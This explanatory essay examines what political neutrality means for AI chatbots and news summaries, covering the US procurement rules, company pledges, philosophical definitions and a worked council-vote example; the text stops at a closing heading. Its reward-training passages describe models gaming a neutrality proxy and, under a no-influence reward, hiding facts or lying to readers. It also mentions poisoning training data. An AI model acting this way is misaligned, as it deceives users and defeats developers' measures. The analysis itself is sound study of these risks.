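# What "neutrality" means as a target for AI systems, and how it can be measured

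## Who wants AI systems to be neutral, and how would one be trained for it?

A politically neutral AI system is, roughly, one that does not favour one side of a political dispute over another. The US government demands neutrality of the AI systems it buys, and leading AI companies promise it to their users. There is no agreed way to check whether a system is neutral, because nobody has settled what neutrality consists of.

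The AI systems here are language models, programs that take in text and calculate which words are likely to come next. By doing this repeatedly, a model can answer a question or summarize a long article. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chatbots that run on such models.

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call chatbots their main source. It is a chapter in a yearly report on news habits by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The growth in weekly use came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, pointed out that weekly use is not rising in the UK or the US.

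About a third of these users (34%) have a chatbot summarise news, and in the UK and Canada no other use is more common. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about it, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the source, so more than half of the users usually read only the chatbot's version. These figures cover standalone chatbots and leave out the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so they probably understate how many people read AI-summarised news.

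### What the US government asks for

The most explicit demand for neutrality is the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. ("Woke" is a hostile label for progressive views on race and gender.) The order leaves the private market alone and concerns only what federal agencies buy. They may buy a language model only if its developer followed two "Unbiased AI Principles":

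- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

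Trump's lead example was an AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. That is a factual error, which the truth-seeking principle would be enough to rule out. The neutrality principle is needed for answers that are factually correct but still favor one side, and the order gives little guidance on those. It defines "agency", "agency head", "LLM" (large language model) and "national security system", but not "neutral", "nonpartisan" or "ideological".

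The nearest thing to a definition is a description of DEI, which includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. But a model that summarises a news report about a lawsuit over systemic racism has to use the concept, and the order draws no line between reporting an idea and incorporating it. The rule for developers also turns on intention and disclosure. A model that picked up a slant from its training text, without anyone wanting it to, would not break that rule, though it might still fail to be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. (Slant here means a text's tendency to favour one side of a dispute, through what it says, leaves out or how it words things.)

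In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent agencies their instructions in a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI", so it gives no example of "ideological dogmas". OMB told agencies to write the principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The memorandum lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

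At a minimum, an agency must ask the seller for the acceptable use policy, the developer's summary of how it trained and tested the model, user guides, and a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests. OMB gave pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test, but it required no particular test and set no pass mark, because Trump's order told it to avoid over-prescription and leave sellers latitude. Two agencies could therefore apply different standards to the same model and both comply. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

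The attempt to turn the principles into contract language drew objections from industry. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, published a first draft of a standard AI clause in March 2026 and a second in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The second draft received more than 75 comments. Many sellers only resell or host a model that another company trained, and one trade group wrote that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

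GSA largely gave way in the final clause. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions with accuracy and objectivity. The truth-seeking principle therefore survived almost word for word, but all that remains of the neutrality principle is the government's right to run automated tests for, among other things, "unsolicited ideological content". The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking is still to follow, as the law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

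Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the cut with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, did not object to testing models for bias, but she did object to the new phrase, because "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". The new phrase leaves the earlier problem of definition unsolved, and whoever writes the automated test will have to solve it.

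The order still stands. On 20 October, a day after GSA's softer clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy reminded Pentagon buyers that compliance with both principles is mandatory and sent them template contract language, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The government is also looking at AI systems beyond those it buys. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

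### What the companies promise

A week before Trump signed the order, OpenAI committed itself in *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) to a chatbot that is objective by default, especially where political, cultural or ideological viewpoints compete, and that users can adjust. Three months later, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it stated the aim more bluntly, saying that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction".

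Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* in November 2025, as the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Its goal is even-handedness, which means giving equally good help to requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, to use neutral terms over loaded ones where possible, and to describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support. It also wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Somebody has to decide which questions have a consensus, and on climate policy or abortion that decision is itself part of the political dispute.

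In its statement, Anthropic said it wants Claude to be unbiased and wants people across the political spectrum to see it as fair. A model could achieve one of these goals without the other, since readers with strong views may mistake a fair account for a hostile one. Anthropic conceded that people in the field have not agreed on what political bias is or how to measure it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has made the same observation about neutrality, adding that many critics believe true neutrality is impossible.

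The White House and the two companies do agree that a model may write something one-sided when a user asks for it, such as the best case for a wealth tax. They expect neutrality when nobody has asked the model to take a side, as when a user simply wants a summary of today's news.

### How a reward changes a model

A developer trains a language model in two broad stages. In the first, a training program has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue text in any style, including a partisan one. In the second stage, the model writes whole answers, and each answer receives a score, called the reward. The program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

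Suppose a model, given a certain article, writes summary A half the time and summary B the other half, and that A gets a reward of 0.8 and B a reward of 0.4. The average reward is 0.6. If the weights change so that the model writes A 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward across many thousands of articles. It favors A whether A is the fairer summary or only longer, blander, or closer to what the scorer happened to like.

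The result of training therefore depends on where the score comes from. The most direct source is people, who rate a model's answers or pick the better of two. But training can use far more answers than people have time to read, so developers often collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate new answers. The reward model then supplies the scores. It reproduces whatever the raters had in common, including their blind spots, and adds errors of its own.

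Instead of collecting new ratings, a developer can also use an AI judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study that Princeton researchers ran just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In the study, 160 ChatGPT users asked the chatbot the same election questions from their own accounts, and two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The Princeton team used the judges to assess a finished product, but a developer could use such scores in training, for instance by giving the highest reward to answers that score zero.

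A classifier is a simpler tool: a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories, such as left, centre and right. After training on several thousand articles with those labels, it can estimate how probable each label is for any new text. The probability of "centre" could then serve as the reward. Whoever labelled the examples decides what counts as centre.

In what it calls character training, Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that come closer to a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as either conservative or liberal. Anthropic also encourages neutrality without changing the model's weights, by using a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation.

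### The trouble with stand-ins

A human rating, an AI judge's score and a classifier's probability are all proxies, which are measurable quantities that people use in place of what they actually want. Proxies are unavoidable, and many work well as long as nobody is trying to raise them. Once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

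A bus company wants to give good service, so it pays its drivers a bonus for running on time. Before the bonus, punctuality was a fair sign of good service. Afterwards, a driver who is running late can keep the bonus by driving past a stop full of waiting passengers, which improves the punctuality figures but makes the service worse.

A model can also learn to exploit a reward for neutrality without becoming more neutral. If a classifier gives its highest scores to text that resembles a centrist newspaper, a model can raise its reward by copying that newspaper's phrasing while still leaving out one side's main argument. The risk is greatest when developers use the same measure to train and test a model, because a model that has learned to exploit the measure will also pass the test. OpenAI wrote that it built its political bias evaluation with both uses in mind.

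For some tasks a developer can avoid most of this. If the task is to multiply 17 by 24, a few lines of code can give a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for any other answer, so the score measures almost exactly what the developer wants.

A news summary can be accurate and still favour one side. Suppose a city council votes 7 to 5 to close a homeless shelter. Sixty people sleep there, and neighbours have complained about thefts for a year. One summary reads "Council votes to close shelter used by 60 people." Another reads "Council votes to close shelter after a year of theft complaints." Each gives one side's reason for caring about the vote and omits the other's. A longer summary could include both facts, but its author would still have to put one first, and choose between "homeless people" and "rough sleepers", or between "complained" and "alleged". Adding detail doesn't remove these choices, because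 a summary has to leave things out.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, expects AI summaries to replace much of the news people now read directly. He argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that accuracy is not a sufficient standard for AI systems that summarize news, because there are many ways to deceive people using only true facts.

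An obvious approach is to have experts write the right answer and score the model by how far its answer is from theirs. OpenAI tried something similar, though for political questions rather than news. It wrote reference responses to illustrate its standard of objectivity and used them to check its AI judge. Even these responses did not score zero on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased).

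## What could "neutral" mean, and can it be achieved?

OpenAI's reference responses may not have scored zero because they were slanted or because the scale was faulty. To tell which, OpenAI would need an independent account of what a neutral answer is, and people who ask for neutrality mean at least five different things by it. The differences show up when a user asks a chatbot whether the country should tax carbon, which means charging companies for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit.

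The simplest way to avoid taking a side is to give no answer. A model asked whether a carbon tax is a good idea can decline outright, or it can offer something related that leaves the question open, such as a definition of the tax. Neither response argues for or against the tax, but the user learns little.

Neutrality can also be procedural, meaning that the model treats every side by the same rule. It writes one paragraph for the tax and one against it, equally long and equally cautious, and does the same for abortion or gun control. A roughly similar rule for American broadcasters, the Fairness Doctrine, was introduced in 1949 and repealed by the regulator in 1987. It required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views on them. The essay *AI's Political Architecture* recounts critics' complaint that the doctrine led networks to avoid contentious issues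 for fear of owing airtime to all comers.

Wikipedia's editors follow a standard called due weight. An article should give each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, and should usually leave out views held by only a tiny minority. The beliefs of the general public and of the editors don't count. Suppose most of the reliable sources on carbon taxes are by economists who support them, while voters are evenly split. A model following due weight would give most of the space to the case for the tax, while a model that weighted views by public opinion would give each side half.

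Neutrality can also mean having no influence. To test for it, a researcher would ask people how strongly they support the tax, have them read the answer, and ask again. The answer is neutral if their support has not changed.

Or a neutral answer might be one that the opposing sides accept. The original statement of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy called for text on which "both supporters and opponents can agree". It made an exception for ideologues who would accept only their own view. Stray has turned this idea into a measure called maximum equal approval, under which the best answer is the one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible.

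An answer about a carbon tax might include the sentence "Most economists who have studied carbon taxes support them." Under due weight, the answer should include it if it is true. A model that takes no position would leave it out. Equal procedure is awkward to apply because opponents have no matching fact about economists, so the model must either drop the sentence or find a counterweight, such as the views of voters. If the sentence makes readers more favorable to the tax, it breaks the rule against influence. Only a survey could settle whether both sides would accept the sentence, since opponents of the tax might see it as fair or as an appeal to authority.

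A refusal leaves readers' beliefs unchanged, but Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that it can be free of slant and still win little approval.

### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Political philosophers have long debated whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and some of their distinctions carry over to AI. Under the definitions in Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), a state breaks neutrality of justification when its basic reason for a policy is a judgement about the value of some way of life. It breaks neutrality of effect when the policy makes one way of life more successful than its rivals, measured against some baseline, and the state does nothing to offset the advantage.

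Neutrality of justification permits too much. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, discusses Convivia, an imaginary country invented by the philosopher Matthew Kramer. In one version, Convivia's government makes Buddhism the state religion because it expects this to promote domestic peace, and it takes no view on whether Buddhism is true. The reason favours no religion, but establishing an official religion is a clear departure from neutrality.

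A company could train a chatbot to flatter the governing party purely to win contracts. The chatbot would be slanted even though the company had made no judgement about the party's merits.

Neutrality of effect has the opposite fault, because almost every law helps some ways of life more than others. Patten observes that even basic liberties such as free speech make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to survive. The liberal philosopher John Rawls abandoned neutrality of effect as impracticable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* says that defenders of state neutrality generally mention it only to set it aside. Tahzib thinks they gave up too much, because someone who ignores effects altogether has no grounds to object when a state's laws, taken together, bring public life into line with one worldview.

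Patten's own proposal is neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to give rival ways of life equal help, regardless of the effects. For example, a town might open a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. If many people want softball and only a handful want cricket, the softball players get their games and the cricketers never raise a team. The town has still treated both groups equally, though the effects are very unequal. Similarly, an AI answer about the carbon tax might give each side a matching paragraph. If one side has the better case, readers may still move towards it, but on Patten's view that doesn't make the answer less neutral.

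The philosopher Joseph Raz held a stricter view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), Raz counted people as fully neutral only if they help or hinder both parties equally, and act as they do because the effect is equal. Raz also wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) start from this remark in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. Even if complete neutrality is impossible, a developer might still get closer to it.

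Raz is an unlikely source of support for that project because, according to Iwasa, he argued that a state can neither achieve neutrality nor even approximate it. In one of his examples, Uruguay had no dealings with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied a useful commodity that only one of the two was short of. If sending nothing hindered that country, neutrality required Uruguay to start shipments in the middle of a war, which most people would call taking sides. Whether Uruguay was neutral depends on the baseline used for comparison, and Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another.

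The two claims are compatible. People can measure how far an action departs from a baseline, but they have to agree on the baseline first, or "closer to neutral" has no fixed meaning. Likewise, somebody has to choose one of the five meanings of "neutral" before anyone can say how close a chatbot's answer about carbon taxes comes to it.

### The case that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as impartiality, which means not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that it is impossible in theory and, at least for now, in practice.

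Fisher and colleagues argue, as part of their theoretical case, that neutrality is itself a value position, since anyone who asks for it is already committed to values such as tolerance and civility. This is true, but someone can be neutral between two parties even if their reasons for neutrality are not neutral. Patten imagines the United States staying out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. The motive is partial, but the United States is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Near the end of their paper, Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept its underlying values.

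They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is a political position like any other. Iwasa offers a numerical version of this argument, which can be illustrated with a carbon tax. If one citizen wants no tax and another wants $100 a tonne, a rate of $50 is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants $50, that rate gives them exactly what they want, and no rate is equally far from all three.

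This is a difficulty for a government, which has to set some rate, even if the rate is zero. A chatbot, however, can describe all three proposals without adopting any of them, though it still has to decide which comes first and how much space each gets.

They argue that silence doesn't solve the problem either, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. Iwasa quotes an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two children ask their father to settle a quarrel. If he stays out of it, the older and stronger child wins. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to discuss the carbon tax favours whichever side has the larger advertising budget. This is a good argument against treating refusal as neutral in its effects, but it doesn't apply to an answer that presents both cases.

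Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can verify neutrality, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. This is a problem for definitions that depend on consequences or intentions. A developer can check equal procedure by comparing answers and acceptance by running a survey, without knowing anyone's motives.

Their technical case concerns how developers make language models. People select the training text and rate the answers, and their biases pass into the model. A policy brief on the same research, Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), puts the conclusion in one line: "it is impossible to build an AI model without biased human input." (HAI is Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.)

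A model's history may explain where slant comes from and give its developer good reason to expect some, but it does not show that every output must be slanted. Even a model that often produces slanted answers can produce a neutral one when there is a standard to check it against. Whether an answer meets a stated definition of neutrality depends on the answer rather than the model's history, so the way to find out is to compare the answer with the definition.

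Stray and colleagues had Americans rate answers from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on 20 political issues. By default, the model's answers scored 0.72 out of 1 with people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 with people on the conservative side. When the same model was told to write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs, its answers scored 0.69 and 0.68. By this measure, most of the slant was gone, even though the biased human input had not changed.

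The argument from biased input is stronger when applied to the measure of neutrality. People choose the definition, write the survey questions and decide who counts as a side, and no one who relied on the result would notice a bias in any of these.

A model picks its words partly at random, so it could be neutral on average but slanted in a particular answer. An engineer would handle this by setting a tolerance, for example that 95 answers in 100 must fall within a certain distance of the target. I think Fisher and colleagues have shown that no system can be neutral in every sense at once and without exception.

 

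### Eight ways of coming closer

Fisher and colleagues regard true neutrality as unachievable, so they propose eight ways of approximating it. Four apply to a single output, three to the behaviour of a whole system, and one to all the AI systems that people use.

| Level | Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss facts they need, such as what their rights are |
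| Output | Avoidance | The model gives a related reply that leaves the question open | The reply can confuse users or hint at a view |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers grow long, and somebody must decide what is reasonable |
| Output | Output transparency | The model gives a biased answer and labels it as biased | The answer can still sway people |
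| System | Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same answer, and similar topics get similar treatment | The shared answer may itself be slanted |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | The biases remain |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases compete | Users face contradictory answers |

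Some of these goals conflict. Uniform neutrality requires a model to give everyone the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires it to give people answers that suit their politics. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar on how language models answer when asked which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. Their answers differed depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani, which violates uniform neutrality but might satisfy reflective neutrality.

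Fisher and colleagues rated each technique for utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency. They define fairness as impartial treatment of all viewpoints, which is nearly their definition of neutrality. They rated output transparency, reflective neutrality and system transparency as failing on fairness, so it is hard to see how these three techniques approximate neutrality, though any of them might be a sensible policy.

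The formula for neutrality through diversity also has a gap. It requires the variance of different models' answers to the same question to exceed some threshold, but variance measures only how widely the answers spread around their average, wherever that average lies. On a scale from −10 to +10, where positive scores favour the carbon tax, ten chatbots scoring from +1 to +10 could exceed the threshold even though they all favour the tax.

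To see which output-level techniques existing models use, the researchers asked them several sets of questions, having decided in advance which technique suited each set. They wanted plain answers to 44 questions about voting and 48 based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, refusals to answer 30 harmful questions, and a range of views in reply to 150 political opinion questions, each worded in 20 ways. The paper focuses on four models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

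OpenAI's GPT-4o came closest to the researchers' choices. It refused all the harmful questions and gave a range of views on 99.3% of the opinion questions. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so on about 21% of the opinion questions, and Meta's Llama 3.3 on 8%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most cautious. The researchers wanted direct answers on human rights, but it gave a range of views 69% of the time and avoided the question 17%.

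GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 outputs from each set, and the agreement rate was 75%, so small differences between models mean little. The larger limitation is that the test measures how often a model did what the researchers thought appropriate. Claude lost marks for presenting several views on human rights because the researchers had already decided that human rights were outside the range of legitimate political disagreement. Many people would agree with that decision, but it did not come from the data.

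### Should an answer leave beliefs unchanged?

The idea that a neutral AI system should have no influence became more pressing after an experiment in early 2024, when Joe Biden was still running for re-election. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at Berkeley had people talk about politics with several language models and compared their voting intentions before and after. Stray reports that people of every political orientation became more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone, but they had told them to include their "own subjective thoughts", so the result is better evidence about chatbots that volunteer opinions than about those that summarise the news.

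Later work supports the general finding. Stray and colleagues cite three more papers, from 2025 and 2026, as evidence that interacting with a language model can change political attitudes. Stanford HAI reports that AI-written messages affected people's attitudes to gun control and climate action, and how they allocated a budget. Fisher and colleagues point to evidence that a biased model can influence people even when they know about the bias, which is a problem for techniques that rely on labels.

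A natural response is to train models to have no such effect. A developer could survey readers before and after each answer and give the highest reward when their support had not changed. If *b*₀ is a reader's support for the carbon tax beforehand and *b*₁ is their support afterwards, the reward is −|*b*₁ − *b*₀|, which is at most zero.

Suppose a reader's support for the bill is 30 out of 100, mainly because they assume the government will keep the money, when in fact the bill would return all of it to households. An answer that mentions this raises their support to 45 and gets a reward of −15, while an answer that leaves it out gets 0. An answer can also get 0 by mentioning it and then adding an alarming but irrelevant point that brings support back to 30. Training would therefore push the model to leave out the most useful fact about the bill or distract the reader from it.

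Stray objects that people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and the reward treats good and bad reasons alike. A model trained on it might hide crucial information from users, argue against them or lie to them to keep their opinions unchanged. Stray compares this to a problem that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016. If engineers penalise a robot for any change from the initial state of its surroundings, the robot will avoid making changes itself and will also resist changes that other people make.

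A developer might relax the rule by requiring only that readers' average view stay the same, so that some could move towards supporting the tax and others away from it. This works when the facts support both sides. When they mostly favour one side, the model has to make the other side seem stronger than it is to keep the average from moving.

The rule also depends on an arbitrary baseline. Tahzib considers a state that tries to be neutral between religions by preserving each one's current share of the population, and objects that past favouritism may have shaped those shares. Similarly, if years of slanted coverage have left people misinformed about carbon taxes, a model that leaves their opinions unchanged preserves the misinformation.

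Stray, then, would consider the shift towards Biden acceptable if the models had persuaded people with better arguments, and unacceptable if they had left out key facts or perspectives. A measured change in opinion does not prove bias by itself, but it is a reason to examine what the model wrote and judge bias from that.

### Facts, values and who counts as a side

This depends heavily on deciding what the facts are. Stray and colleagues restrict their study to questions of value, such as "do you favor carbon taxes?", rather than factual ones, such as whether climate change is occurring. The distinction is useful, but it is hard to answer the question about carbon taxes without also addressing whether climate change is occurring. An answer also has to deal with questions such as how much a tax of $50 a tonne would reduce emissions, a factual matter on which competent economists might give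 different figures. And it has to address whether today's drivers should pay to protect people who are not yet born, which data can't settle.

*AI's Political Architecture* recommends that a model set out the main perspectives when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values, and state the conclusion plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. One mistake is to treat a settled question as contested. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. The opposite mistake, presenting a contested judgement as settled, is harder to catch because people who share the judgement will not notice anything wrong.

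The essay calls it "enormously difficult" to decide when evidence is settled, and proposes that developers publish how their models decide. Outsiders could then challenge the standard, but people at the company would still have set it. The US government's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, raise the same problem, because an agency has to decide whether a question is factual before it can tell which principle applies.

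Even on a pure question of values, someone has to decide which positions deserve to be included. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested a rough test: if a significant minority holds a view, it should be easy to name prominent people who hold it, and a view without such adherents generally doesn't belong in the encyclopedia. Wikipedia's editors argue, sometimes for years, about which sources are reliable enough to count. A chatbot has to make the same decision in seconds, usually without anyone checking it.

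Patten would exclude some positions on principle. He defends neutrality as a way to give everyone a fair opportunity to live by their own ideals, so his argument does not protect people whose ideals require them to deny others that opportunity. Stray instead considers how many people hold a position and how much depends on it. On this approach, a chatbot need not mention the flat Earth every time someone asks about geography, but it should engage with the best arguments for a flat Earth when the user believes in one or when an important policy depends on the question.

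Software can help find the sides of an issue. Pol.is, an online platform for public deliberation, groups people by the opinions they express, and the system behind Community Notes on X infers opposing camps from data about its users. Neither method determines how small a group must be before a model may ignore it. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five groups on any issue. Stray also warns that someone could plant false material in a model's training data to make a fringe position look popular.

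Even the carbon tax debate may have more than two sides. One opponent might think global warming is a hoax, while another thinks it is so urgent that the government should ban coal instead of taxing it. A for-or-against survey would put both on the same side, but a summary of the case against the tax that one considered fair would seem absurd to the other.

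## What would a neutral news summary be?

A chatbot can draw on anything in its training text to answer a question about carbon taxes, but when it summarises the news it works mostly from particular articles, which may already be slanted.

Suppose a city council votes 6 to 3 to move $4 million from police overtime to a crisis team of nurses and counsellors who answer mental health calls. A left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet all report the vote accurately, but they include different details.

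| Fact | Left-leaning | Centrist | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted 6 to 3 to move the $4 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In a one-year trial, the team answered 1,900 calls and asked for police help on 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| An officer shot and killed a man during a mental health call last year | Yes | No | No |
| Police take nine minutes on average to reach an emergency, up from seven two years ago | No | Yes | Yes |
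| The police union says the cut will leave night shifts short of officers | No | No | Yes |

A chatbot could turn these reports into any of four summaries:

- **A, plain and complete.** "The city council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to move $4 million from police overtime to a team that answers mental health calls. In a one-year trial, the team answered 1,900 calls and asked for police help on 40 of them. Last year an officer shot and killed a man during a mental health call. Police now take nine minutes on average to reach an emergency, up from seven two years ago. The police union says the cut will leave night shifts short of officers."
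- **B, plain and selective.** "The city council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to move $4 million from police overtime to a team that answers mental health calls. In a one-year trial, the team answered 1,900 calls and asked for police help on 40 of them. Last year an officer shot and killed a man during a mental health call."
- **C, one sentence for each side.** "Supporters of the council's decision to move $4 million from police overtime to a mental health crisis team say it will send trained staff to people who need care. Opponents say it will leave too few officers to respond to emergencies."
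- **D, shared facts only.** "The city council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to move $4 million from police overtime to a team that answers mental health calls."

B is the first three sentences of A. Each is true and plainly worded, and a line-by-line check against the articles would find no mistakes. B still favours the council majority because it leaves out the opponents' facts, which come later in A.

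The five meanings of "neutral" give different verdicts on the four summaries:

| Meaning | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying nothing about the dispute | Fails | Fails | Fails | Meets |
| Treating both sides by the same rule | Meets, with two facts each | Fails | Meets | Meets, since neither side gets any space |
| Due weight | Probably meets | Fails | Meets only if reliable sources give the sides equal prominence | Fails |
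| Leaving readers' views unchanged | Unclear | Probably fails | Unclear | Probably meets |
| Acceptable to both sides | Probably meets | Fails | Possibly | Possibly |

The last two rows are guesses that only a survey of readers could confirm. D does well in the table, but it omits why anyone cared about the vote. Its rule also excludes any fact that even one outlet leaves out. If the right-leaning outlet hadn't reported the 6–3 split, D wouldn't have included it either. A chatbot that applied the same rule to twenty articles might have almost nothing left to report.

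### Framing

Communication researchers would say the left-leaning and right-leaning outlets framed the vote differently. Framing means selecting and wording facts so that one reading of an event stands out. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, listed four things a frame can do: define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. In the left-leaning report, the problem is that armed officers answer calls that need a nurse, and the crisis team is the remedy. In the right-leaning report, the problem is that help arrives late, and the council has just made it worse.

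Framing can work through wording alone. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One response would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Given this wording, 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% of a second group chose it when it was described as one in which 400 people would die.

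In the council story, a writer could say that the council "moved", "cut", "stripped" or "reinvested" the $4 million. An editor who sees only the summary can spot "stripped" and replace it. Slant in the choice of facts is harder to catch, because the editor has to know what the writer left out and decide whether it mattered. For example, an editor couldn't tell from B alone that police response times had risen.

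Adding the missing facts may not be enough, either. Entman distinguished between including scattered opposing facts and challenging the dominant frame. He argued that reporters can follow the rules of objectivity and still leave most readers with one side's interpretation. If an editor put the headline "Council raids police budget as emergency response slows" above summary A, the summary would still contain all five facts, but readers would see the supporters' facts as excuses for a bad decision.

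Sometimes every outlet frames an issue the same way. Before the Gulf War of 1991, according to Entman, US news coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions now with war probably later. Political leaders had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation, so journalists did not treat it as newsworthy. Even a summary that perfectly balanced the coverage would have left negotiation out. The three reports on the council could have a similar gap if nobody mentioned that the city could pay for the crisis team by raising parking charges.

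Entman also cautioned that a frame in a text won't necessarily affect readers, who bring their own ideas to it. A reader whose brother died waiting for an ambulance will notice the response times wherever the writer puts them.

### The choices a summariser makes

Even a writer trying to be fair has to choose an order for the facts. A puts the supporters' facts first, so a reader who stops after three sentences has read exactly B. Starting with response times would favor the opponents. Alternating the facts would reduce the advantage to either side.

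Choosing facts includes choosing what to compare them with. If the city spends $22 million a year on police overtime, the council has moved 18% of it. If the whole police budget is $200 million, the same sum is 2% of that budget. Both percentages are correct, and each side will prefer a different one.

Attribution is another choice. Summary A states the result of the trial outright but puts "the police union says" in front of the warning about night shifts. There is good reason to do this because the result is a count and the warning is a forecast. An opponent of the move might still notice that only their side's point is attributed. Writing "the team claims to have answered 1,900 calls" would treat the two alike but cast doubt on a number nobody disputes.

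The summariser also has to choose sources, both the articles and the people quoted in them. This choice limits all the others, because a chatbot that has read only the left-leaning report can't include the response times.

### Neutral towards what?

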